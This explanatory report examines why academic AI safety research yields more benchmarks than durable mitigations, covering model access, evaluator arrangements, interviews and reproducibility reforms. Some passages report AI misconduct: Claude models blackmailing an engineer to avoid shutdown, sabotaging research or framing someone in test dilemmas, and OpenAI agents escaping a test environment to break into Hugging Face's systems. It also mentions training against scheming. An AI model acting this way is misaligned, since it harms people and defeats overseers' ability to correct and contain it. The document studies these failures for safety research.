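AI coding tools save people's time rather than GPU-hours, and it isn't obvious that they help benchmark developers more than mitigation developers. Suppose a benchmark and a mitigation each take 120 days, half of them spent on programming. A tool that halves programming time shortens both to 90 days. Benchmark developers save more time only if programming is a larger share of their work, or if models also write the questions. But models can write training data for mitigations too, as in the Geodesic study.

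Even with coding tools, people have to check that a benchmark's questions are sound, and a mitigation group has to wait for its training runs. With a small model the wait is days long, so the tools could shorten both kinds of project by a similar amount. With a large model, the wait may take up most of the remaining time. Hao and colleagues asked authors when their projects began and ended but not how long they spent programming, so their survey can't show which kind of project could save more time.

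## What outsiders can study in a closed model

Academics can measure failures in the leading closed models, but they can't retrain those models to fix them, however much computing power they have. Many people therefore blame limited access for the surplus of benchmarks.

### Six kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, people can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the workings, such as output probabilities or the activity of some neurons. White-box access includes the weights and the freedom to fine-tune them. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how a developer built and deployed the model. For mitigation research, a finer division is more useful:

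| Access | What outsiders can measure | Mitigations they can try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Scores on most benchmarks | Prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs |
| Output probabilities | Preferences between two wordings, as in StereoSet | Methods that adjust the choice of words, such as Self-Debias, if the service gives enough probabilities |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Behaviour after training on chosen examples | New training data, but usually not a new loss such as BMBI's |
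| Weights | Activity inside the model | Changes to later training or to the model's internals |
| Training data | Whether test questions leaked into training | Adding or removing data, for a group that can afford to train again |
| Usage records | How often a failure happens to real users | None directly, but they show whether a deployed mitigation works |

Query access to a model is enough for most benchmarks, but the only mitigations it lets researchers study are those that sit outside the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get this level of access.

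Access to output probabilities varies by company. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives them for a few of the likeliest tokens, while some other companies give none. Researchers can estimate a missing probability by asking the same question many times, but this is slow. If the true probability is 10%, getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes

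0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01² = 900 queries

Companies have a reason to hold these numbers back, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and other details of its design.

Usage records are sometimes easier to get than weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business that deploys another company's model can hold the prompts, the logs and a trace of what an AI agent did. A university could therefore work with a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, to study real use without involving the model's developer.

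How much deeper access helps depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the probes' size, number of queries and level of access to the audited model. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of unfairness. More queries and larger probes helped more there than internal access. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to a different one, and access to the inner layers was decisive. The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Access to one internal layer provided most of the improvement, but for kinds of lie absent from the probes' training data, more access did not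 always help.

These results are a poor guide to what mitigation research needs, because all three tasks are measurements. An auditor may be able to make up for missing access with more queries, but queries can't change a model's weights. Goyal and colleagues needed complete access to run the experiments, so they trained 3,150 small classifiers and used language models that anyone can download.

### Terms of use, suspended accounts and withdrawn models

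Outsiders usually query a closed model as customers. The terms of use may forbid what a safety test requires, such as asking for dangerous instructions, and the developer may suspend the account of anyone who tries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make a legal commitment and a technical one. The legal commitment is not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow the company's policy for reporting weaknesses. The company would waive conflicting terms of use and treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under the technical commitment, the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer an appeal against suspensions and reinstate anyone it had penalized by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, and would not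 block research for being against its interests.

Companies fairly object that a researcher collecting harmful answers looks much like a criminal doing the same. The proposal addresses this through both the appeals and the reporting policy. But each company writes its own policy, so it would still decide much of what counts as good faith.

Researchers were still asking for legal protection in September 2026, when more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. It covers evaluators who work inside companies, whereas the 2024 proposal would protect anyone who follows the rules. Companies may want protection too. Strauss and colleagues note that disclosing logs or training data could expose a company to liability, and think some form of safe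 harbour is probably necessary before outsiders get regular access to that material.

Legal protection would not help with models that disappear. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that independent replication requires continued access to the same version of a model, even after newer ones replace it. Once a developer withdraws a version, nobody outside can check earlier results on it. Mitigation studies are especially vulnerable because they compare a model before and after a change. If the developer updates the model in between, then

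measured improvement = effect of the mitigation + effect of the update

and researchers who have only queries may be unable to separate the two. Benchmark scores also go out of date, but a score for one version on one day is still a valid result.

Outsiders also know little about how people use closed models. Strauss and colleagues list four things that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and algorithms, and internal evaluation results. Independent researchers rely on incomplete incident databases, chat data that are old or heavily aggregated, and their own tests. They can show that a filter blocks harmful answers on a benchmark, but not whether it makes much difference to users.

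### A mitigation study inside Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer can do with full access to its own models. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic group wanted to know why Claude did this and how to stop it.

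Their diagnosis relied on knowledge of Claude's training. Almost all the data meant to make Claude 4 harmless came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, while in the dilemmas it acted on its own with tools such as email. They concluded that the training had not covered such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from science fiction and other text. An outsider could have found the blackmail by querying the model, but could only have guessed at the cause.

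The group then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different materials and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
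| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude produced the advice data by writing a first answer to each user and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The advice data also gave better results on a broader automated assessment than the sets of similar dilemmas did, although it looks much less like the tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the general problem. This could also affect academic work such as BMBI, which Ma and colleagues both trained and tested on BBQ.

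In another experiment, the group trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so they have the deployment that most academic mitigations lack, but they have not had the same independent scrutiny. The group acknowledges that undocumented details of Anthropic's systems may matter and that other developers' models may respond differently. The study is also weak evidence that access made the difference, because Anthropic also had ample computing power and a commercial reason to fix its own product.

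### What outsiders could repeat

A university group could repeat the central comparison on an open-weight model. The published account gives the steps for making the advice data and several of the prompts. The group could train one copy of the model on advice and another on dilemmas like those in the test, then leave out the rewriting step to see whether it matters as much as it did for Claude. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, one pass over 3 million tokens takes about 20 minutes of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating the data and running the tests would take much longer.

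The group could not start from the model underlying Claude, or use Anthropic's chat data and reinforcement-learning environments. It would also have trouble ruling out that its model had read about the tests during training. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Outsiders can do the same with an old enough open-weight model, or search the training data if the developer has released it. A small model might also be too confused by the scenario to attempt blackmail, which would leave no blackmail for a mitigation to reduce.

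Outsiders have already run an experiment similar to the one with documents and stories, in the Geodesic Research project mentioned earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained with added invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In scenarios with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model with discussion of AI removed, 51% for the one given bad examples and 9% for the one given good examples. In scenarios with no matching documents, the good examples still cut the rate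 from 40% to 6%.

The benefit persisted after the group trained the models to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The method reduced scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points on average. Because the group shared its models, data and tests, others can re-test the result or build on it.

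Tice and colleagues posted this work some months before Anthropic's study, so outsiders don't always have to wait for a company to find a promising mitigation. But each training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which is more computing time than most university groups can get. Choosing between two written answers is also an easier test than acting alone with access to email.

### Did open-weight models lead to more mitigations?

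If limited access to models were the main obstacle, academics should have produced more mitigations once they could download capable ones. This became much easier in July 2023, when Meta released the weights of Llama 2. Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of mitigation papers that would show whether output rose. The continued growth in safety datasets doesn't show this either, because dataset counts miss many mitigations.

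Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's release a few months earlier would probably have increased work of every kind. Open-weight models also help benchmark developers, by giving them more models to test and full output probabilities. The largest ones need more hardware than most academics have. Many open-weight models also come without their training data, so a group may be able to change a model but not find out why it fails.

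A fairer test would compare mitigations that need weights with those that don't, such as prompts and filters:

relative growth = growth in mitigations that need weights ÷ growth in other mitigations

Suppose that papers on mitigations that need weights rose from 20 to 60 a year while papers on prompts and filters rose from 10 to 30. Both would have tripled, giving a relative growth of 1, and the release of weights would be an unlikely cause. If papers on prompts and filters had only doubled, relative growth would be 1.5, which would fit the access explanation. This comparison is also imperfect, because newer models follow instructions better, which makes prompts more attractive.

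Older research is more informative about whether mitigations last. Word embeddings, BERT and GPT-2 were all completely open to researchers, yet the debiasing methods for them did poorly in re-tests. Lack of access may reduce how many mitigations academics attempt, but it can't explain those failures.

### Ways in, and what they cost

Outsiders have the most freedom when they buy queries, because they can choose what to test and publish without the developer's permission, as long as they follow the terms of use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because queries test the actual system and are easy to repeat on a large scale, whereas deeper inspection can take up a lot of a company's time. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites an argument that query-only evaluations offer "limited insights to help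 address failures", which is a serious drawback for anyone designing a mitigation.

Companies also give some academics access through partnerships. According to Strauss and colleagues, these partnerships usually come with tight restrictions and require the company's approval to publish. That is a considerable risk for a doctoral student whose degree depends on publishing.

One possible compromise is the "de facto white-box" access described in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which lets outsiders run any process they like on a model but not copy its weights. A university group could then train a closed model with BMBI's extra loss on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues think such access methods could reduce the risk of theft, though the privacy tools that might support them are not yet efficient enough to use reliably at scale.

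Government institutes can test some models before release, but sometimes only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. Institutes also answer to governments. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

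Since September 2026, most of the argument has been about evaluators who work inside companies. That summer, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Three outside researchers investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they could examine only seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

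OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not employee-like. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected internal evaluations.

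Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask it to redact any non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report.

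These terms fall short of the AI Evaluator Forum letter, which would allow only temporary redactions to protect a few critical interests and would give evaluators the same access as senior staff doing similar work. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

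Anthropic appears to have gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. This could keep academics from doing the cross-company comparisons that make independent research useful.

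None of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot is a university, and the pilot is for assessing models and safeguards, not for trying out new ones. Joint projects sometimes get closer to mitigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. The training methods, however, were OpenAI's. A university group with its own method would normally have to develop it on an open-weight model and hope that a company tries it, as OpenAI did with Geodesic's data.

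## Interviews with people who build and use benchmarks

Cost and access limit which projects academics can take on, but academics still choose among the feasible ones. Several research groups have interviewed people who make or use benchmarks and datasets about the reasons for their choices.

### Five developers of safety benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media and gave each a $60 gift card. They interviewed each person over Zoom for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026. Four participants worked in industry and one in academia, though two of the industry participants had long experience in both. Their work covered subjects including bias, toxicity and mental health.

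The interviewers mainly wanted to know what developers do when the thing a benchmark measures changes, for example when a new kind of health misinformation spreads. If a participant had never faced this, the interviewers described a hypothetical case and asked how the participant's team would respond.

Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. This developer expects published questions to leak into training data almost at once, and so gives each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to keep improving a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing nothing about whether anyone had adopted it. The developer who worked on mental health said an update would need new data, which are hard to get in that field.

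That benchmark also took a lot of work to make. Even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counts as harm, so the developer held training sessions and group discussions and had experts label the data in several rounds. Another participant thought such disagreement should stay in the data, because stereotypes differ between parts of the world and a benchmark should cover the range of opinion, though that approach also sounds slow.

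### Makers who can't see their users

Economic theory predicts that people will neglect upkeep when others get most of the benefit. The developers Li and colleagues interviewed had the further problem of often not knowing whether anyone else was benefiting. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but still couldn't tell whether any model developer or start-up had adopted it. Two participants who had tailored or tested their benchmarks with clients still lacked wider feedback.

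Li and colleagues write that earlier work on AI benchmarks had not documented this, but dataset makers had described much the same thing. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had assembled image or language datasets with fairness in mind. These curators couldn't track who used their data, and they too found citations a poor substitute.

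In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) started from a list of the most cited datasets of the time and interviewed 18 creators between July and September 2022, most of them at universities and non-profits. The datasets included the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE and several huge collections of training data. Even for these well-known datasets, it was unclear beyond citations how much companies used them. The creator of Amazon Reviews, a public collection of product reviews, got queries from people at Amazon and thought they were probably using it while they waited for permission to use the company's own data.

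Early benchmark makers had more contact with their users. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking based on documents rather than interviews, describes a set of handwritten letters and digits that W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs helped collect on punch cards. In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. Anyone who wanted the data from him had to ask, so he could know which laboratories had it. Free downloads reach far more people, but the creator may never hear from any of them.

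An academic whose mitigation a company quietly adopts is in the same position, so missing feedback could discourage upkeep of both kinds of work.

### What a score decides

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about benchmarks with 19 people in the United States, held in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Some had decided against using benchmarks.

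All 19 interviewees found scores useful for comparing models, such as a new version with the old one. In research, a better score was enough for a method to count as better, and one team leader said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy jobs needed to know whether a model was good enough for its purpose, which they couldn't learn from comparing models.

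Bad scores generally had more influence than good ones. When a score dropped, engineers looked for a mistake, and one research engineer said that a very poor result could end a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

Participants gave several reasons for distrusting public benchmarks:

- A researcher who builds safety tests for a company said that its safety policy is its own, so public tests don't fit.
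- The software developer had read through MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and found many questions irrelevant or simply wrong.
- An engineer who was writing tests for particular industrial uses kept the data secret so that no model could train on them.
- A chief technology officer's company judged its models by hand, because the changes that mattered were too subtle for automatic scoring.

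Academics could address wrong answers, but they can't keep a published test secret or base one on a policy they have never seen. Better maintenance would therefore win over only some of these users.

A good score doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt a method, either. Orr and Kang write that Netflix offered $1 million for a way of recommending films that was 10% more accurate than its own. A team won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. A mitigation that does well on a benchmark can fail to reach users for the same reason.

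### Private tests and public scores

The industry participants in Li and colleagues' study said they didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One participant described these methods together as a system that constantly adapts.

Yet companies often cite published benchmarks in their announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) lists 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. That count isn't limited to safety benchmarks, but developers had reported results on open safety datasets for 13 of the 29 releases that Röttger and colleagues checked in 2024.

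The two findings are compatible if companies use public benchmarks to advertise a model and private tests to decide whether it is ready. Several interviewees saw it that way. A doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that people run the usual tests because everyone else does, and a venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda. One of the five safety developers said that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. It is also possible that the four industry participants work for companies or teams that don't write model release reports.

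*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with developers, 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias was declining. In the interviews, developers described giving low priority to disclosures about matters such as the origin of training data unless those disclosures helped a product's adoption or satisfied a rule. If the same priorities apply to bias scores, a company may have run a test such as BBQ and seen no reason to mention it. Even when a release report includes a score, that doesn't show that the benchmark affected any decision.

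### Is a benchmark the safe choice?

One doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that a conference will probably reject a new benchmark because it presents no method, so a PhD student gains nothing from building one. Critics of academic research, by contrast, often assume that a benchmark is an easy way to get published.

The student's claim doesn't match the acceptance rates at NeurIPS, where the datasets track still accepted a higher share of papers than the main track in 2023. The student may have been thinking of other conferences, and students who believe that benchmarks aren't worth the effort may avoid them whatever the true acceptance rate.

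Interviewees disagree about how much respect data work gets. One of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed called data "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, about two-thirds of them academics, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Participants agreed that the field used to undervalue data work but said that respect for it was growing. These interviews ended in May 2023, six months before the curators' began, so a later improvement can't explain the difference. The curators may have more reason to feel overlooked because they specialise in fair datasets.

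The safe projects that the language researchers described were applications of an influential new technique to one task after another, not benchmarks. Participants called these projects easy and likely to succeed, and some had done them early in their careers as a hedge against longer, riskier work. Once the obvious applications run out, more people study the technique's flaws, including bias.

In trustworthiness research, the equivalent safe project might be applying a familiar debiasing method to a new model. That would produce more mitigations without making them much more durable. These accounts therefore fit a shortage of lasting mitigations better than a surplus of benchmarks.

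The dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed also said they were rushed, citing conference deadlines, funding pressure and the fear that a rival was building something similar. One had wanted equal numbers of men and women in a dataset but kept a mostly male sample for lack of time and money. Another said that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reviews, which gets candid authors rejected more often.

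Two of the 30 curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed, who had moved towards small evaluation datasets, came closest to giving a reason for preferring tests to remedies. One doubted that people would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. A small group can produce a useful test but not a training set that large. This reason concerns whether anyone would use the work, not whether a conference would accept it. It may be weaker now, because Anthropic's researchers later improved Claude's behaviour with a fairly small set of advice data.

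### What nobody has asked

There seem to be no published interviews with academics about why they chose to work on mitigations or why they stopped. The studies of safety developers, benchmark users, fair-dataset curators, dataset creators and language researchers include 98 interviews in total, but none of the studies was designed to address this question.

Few studies have examined why academic researchers build benchmarks rather than durable mitigations, and surveys have focused on other questions. Chu and colleagues asked 42 safety researchers 17 questions and report their views on how to measure a benchmark's adoption and what its code should include. Most wanted at least a minimal example that runs. NeurIPS asked its authors and reviewers about the review process. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* discusses researchers' motives but infers them from the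 literature.

Interviews would be a sensible way to examine it, because counts of papers can't reveal reasons. Even a small number can bring an unexpected reason to light. Suppose that 10% of developers have a particular reason for neglecting their benchmarks and would mention it if asked. With n developers chosen at random,

chance that at least one mentions it = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 41% for five interviews and 99.5% for fifty.

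Small samples give poor estimates of how common something is. Four of the five safety developers had never updated their benchmarks. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28% to 99%. If it had been 40 out of 50, the interval would run from about 66% to 90%.

The interviewees were not a random sample, and interviewing more people recruited the same way wouldn't correct that. Li and colleagues relied mostly on their own contacts and social media, while Orr and Crawford began with highly cited datasets. Neither approach is likely to reach someone who spent two years on a mitigation, abandoned it and left the field. Participants also like to appear competent, and few will tell an interviewer that they wrote a benchmark because it was easy. Interviewers might learn more by asking academics about the last project they dropped, then comparing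 their answers with old drafts, grant applications and reviews.

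## Proposals for more lasting mitigations and what is known of their effects

There seems to be no study showing that any reform has made mitigations last longer. Two of the largest changes at conferences began only in 2026, and several other proposals have not been put into practice. Most of the evidence so far concerns how many people took part and what they found when they re-ran published work.

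### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS renamed its datasets track Evaluations & Datasets and made evaluation itself a subject of research. Its definition of evaluation now includes user studies, audits and metrics as well as benchmarks. Researchers can submit critiques of existing benchmarks, re-runs of other people's evaluations and negative results. These changes are meant to address weak tests and reviewers who value only novelty.

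The rules for datasets have become stricter. Authors must state which claims their data can support, as well as the assumptions and limits. For a bias test like BBQ, they might write that a good score supports a claim about stereotypes in multiple-choice answers, but not a claim that the model would treat job applicants fairly. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a dataset presented as an end in itself does not meet its standard.

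This may well lead to better benchmarks, but it gives researchers little reason to switch to working on mitigations. Authors choose from eight types of contribution, five for evaluations and three for datasets, and none is for methods that reduce a failure. The track does accept training data if the authors explain how to judge the models trained on it, so a set of conversations for making chatbots less biased could be accepted. A new training method would normally still go to the main track and, as usual, be compared with competing methods.

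NeurIPS's welcome for negative results is similarly limited, because it wants a paper's main contribution to be a better understanding of evaluation. A group whose debiasing method failed on newer models would have a good case for acceptance if it had also found that the standard bias score doesn't show the failure, but a weaker one otherwise. The new scope could draw effort towards evaluation, because NeurIPS expects it to suit some work that previously went to the main track.

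The track's first decisions under the new scope came out in September 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect. The track's history suggests that a dedicated track attracts work. Its founders created it in 2021 partly because NeurIPS received so few papers on data and benchmarks, and submissions had more than quadrupled by 2025, though ChatGPT surely contributed. A track for mitigations with follow-up results might attract more of those too, but no large conference seems to have tried one.

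### Reproduction as a publication

Since 2018, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has invited researchers to repeat published work, and in 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, such studies get little credit under the field's usual standard of novelty, so the organisers have added rewards over the years, starting with journal publication and later including posters at NeurIPS and, in 2025, a conference at Princeton. Authors must now have their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* before the track considers it. A careful failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a confirmation.

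The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. Judging by the titles, at least four re-test mitigations. Two examine the same fairness method, FACTER, and share a co-author. Another examines a defence against the use of AI to alter someone's photograph, and the fourth examines a way of finding and reducing visual biases. Four out of 16 is a good share, but NeurIPS's main track accepts thousands of papers a year, so the new track can check only a tiny fraction of them.

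The track can also show little about durability. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits it to studies of work published since the start of 2025, and the journal had to accept each study by 30 September 2026. No study could follow a method for more than 21 months after publication, and BMBI and the debiasing methods for BERT were too old to qualify. NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment, and dropping the age limit would make it much more useful for studying durability.

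### Thousands of re-runs in one summer

Coding agents have made it much easier to attempt a reproduction. In the summer of 2026, two projects re-ran papers from that year's ICML. SAI, co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, looked at the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks and completed 105 reproductions, according to Huxiu's Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Hugging Face ran the other project as a public challenge, and Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports the results.

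| | SAI | Hugging Face challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 105 | 2,226 |
| Best results | 8 papers with more than 80% of claims reproduced | 266 papers fully reproduced |
| Share of papers | 8% | 12% |
| Cost per paper | median of about $8,900 | about $9 in credits and prizes |

The $9 is the organisers' spending divided by the number of papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered 750 participants $20 of computing credit each, and Hugging Face added $4,000 in prizes. Participants may also have paid for their own agents, but the difference in cost is still very large. Many of the cheap reproductions covered only small versions of the original experiments.

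They were also unreliable. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In a Hugging Face forum post, a participant counted 405 claims that the challenge's automated judge had marked verified for some entries and falsified for others. One was a mathematical claim about a range of values. An agent that tested the end of the range found the claim false, while an agent that tested four smaller values got the opposite verdict.

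Agents may be more dependable when they look for problems that a person can then check. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 main-track papers with their code. It found code for 87 papers, but it found the code behind every traced result for only 8% of the sample. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported and judged 1.7% of them mistaken and another 8.3% trivial.

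Better agents will probably make thorough re-tests cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. But neither ICML project separated mitigations from other papers, and both took place within weeks of the conference. The projects measured whether published results could be repeated, not whether methods still worked on later models.

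### A track for refutations

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conferences publish critiques of papers whose results can be reproduced but don't support their conclusions. Conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to a paper, and nobody can force authors to withdraw their work. A critique published elsewhere may reach few readers. The paper gives the example of a reply that has about 2% as many citations as the famous paper on adversarial examples it responds to.

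One of their cases is a mitigation that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. The method was supposed to protect privacy by condensing training data into a small artificial set. Nicholas Carlini and others replied that it gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that DP-SGD did better. They also found that the supporting proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

Reviewers in the proposed track would judge whether a critique is rigorous, substantial and constructive, and how influential its target is. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. No large conference seems to have opened such a track, although NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025. Three of the proposal's authors have since won an award in the reproducibility track for a critique of min-p, a text-generation method, so existing venues have some room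 for such work.

Refutations can also be wrong. Researchers who challenged a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose catching such errors through strict review and several rounds of discussion. They acknowledge that much of their case rests on anecdotes because there is little systematic evidence.

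A refutations track could also make the shortage of mitigations worse. A cautious researcher who expects more public refutations may prefer to write a benchmark instead of a mitigation, because a broken defence looks worse than a saturated benchmark. Conferences could reduce this risk by giving confirmations the same prominence as refutations, which is the stated plan for the reproducibility track.

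### Zhang's recommendations

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang asks the field to treat defences as first-class scientific contributions. Zhang accepts that some areas may still need mostly attacks, and does not ask for less attack research or for equal numbers of attack and defence papers. The paper's recommendations fall under five headings, and the right-hand column of the table gives the closest example from earlier sections.

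| Recommendation | Obstacle | Closest example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger public research on defences | Attacks often earn more credit for less proof | Grants from the UK's Alignment Project |
| More realistic evaluation of defences | Many tests use weak attacks or unrealistic conditions | Re-tests of debiasing methods that also measured lost ability |
| Clearer routes to deployment, including engineering, secure hardware and hardening based on red-team results | Universities seldom run products | OpenAI's experiments with Geodesic's data |
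| Institutional support for mitigation work, including benchmark maintenance | Publication counts miss this work | Google's upkeep of its private-training library |
| Better ways for companies to share what they learn about defence | Company defences often stay secret | Anthropic's account of how it reduced blackmail by Claude |

Zhang specifies no interventions to achieve these aims and calls the design of good incentives an open question, so there is nothing yet to test. A funder or conference would first have to turn an aim into a specific intervention, such as a prize for defences that still work after three years.

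### Claims with a stated scope

Zhang's analysis does point towards one definite change. Instead of expecting a defence to protect against everything, reviewers could judge it by a claim whose scope its authors state:

scoped claim: on inputs of type S, the protected model fails at most a share q of the time

Anyone who can sample inputs of type S can test a claim about how often a system fails on them. If n independent random inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A thousand inputs without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This rule doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst input, so a security claim also needs a limit on the attacker, such as a maximum number of attempts.

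A stated scope can make claims easier to refute. InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, won second place in a Bell Labs prize. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that its creators called it private without defining the word, so nobody could prove them wrong.

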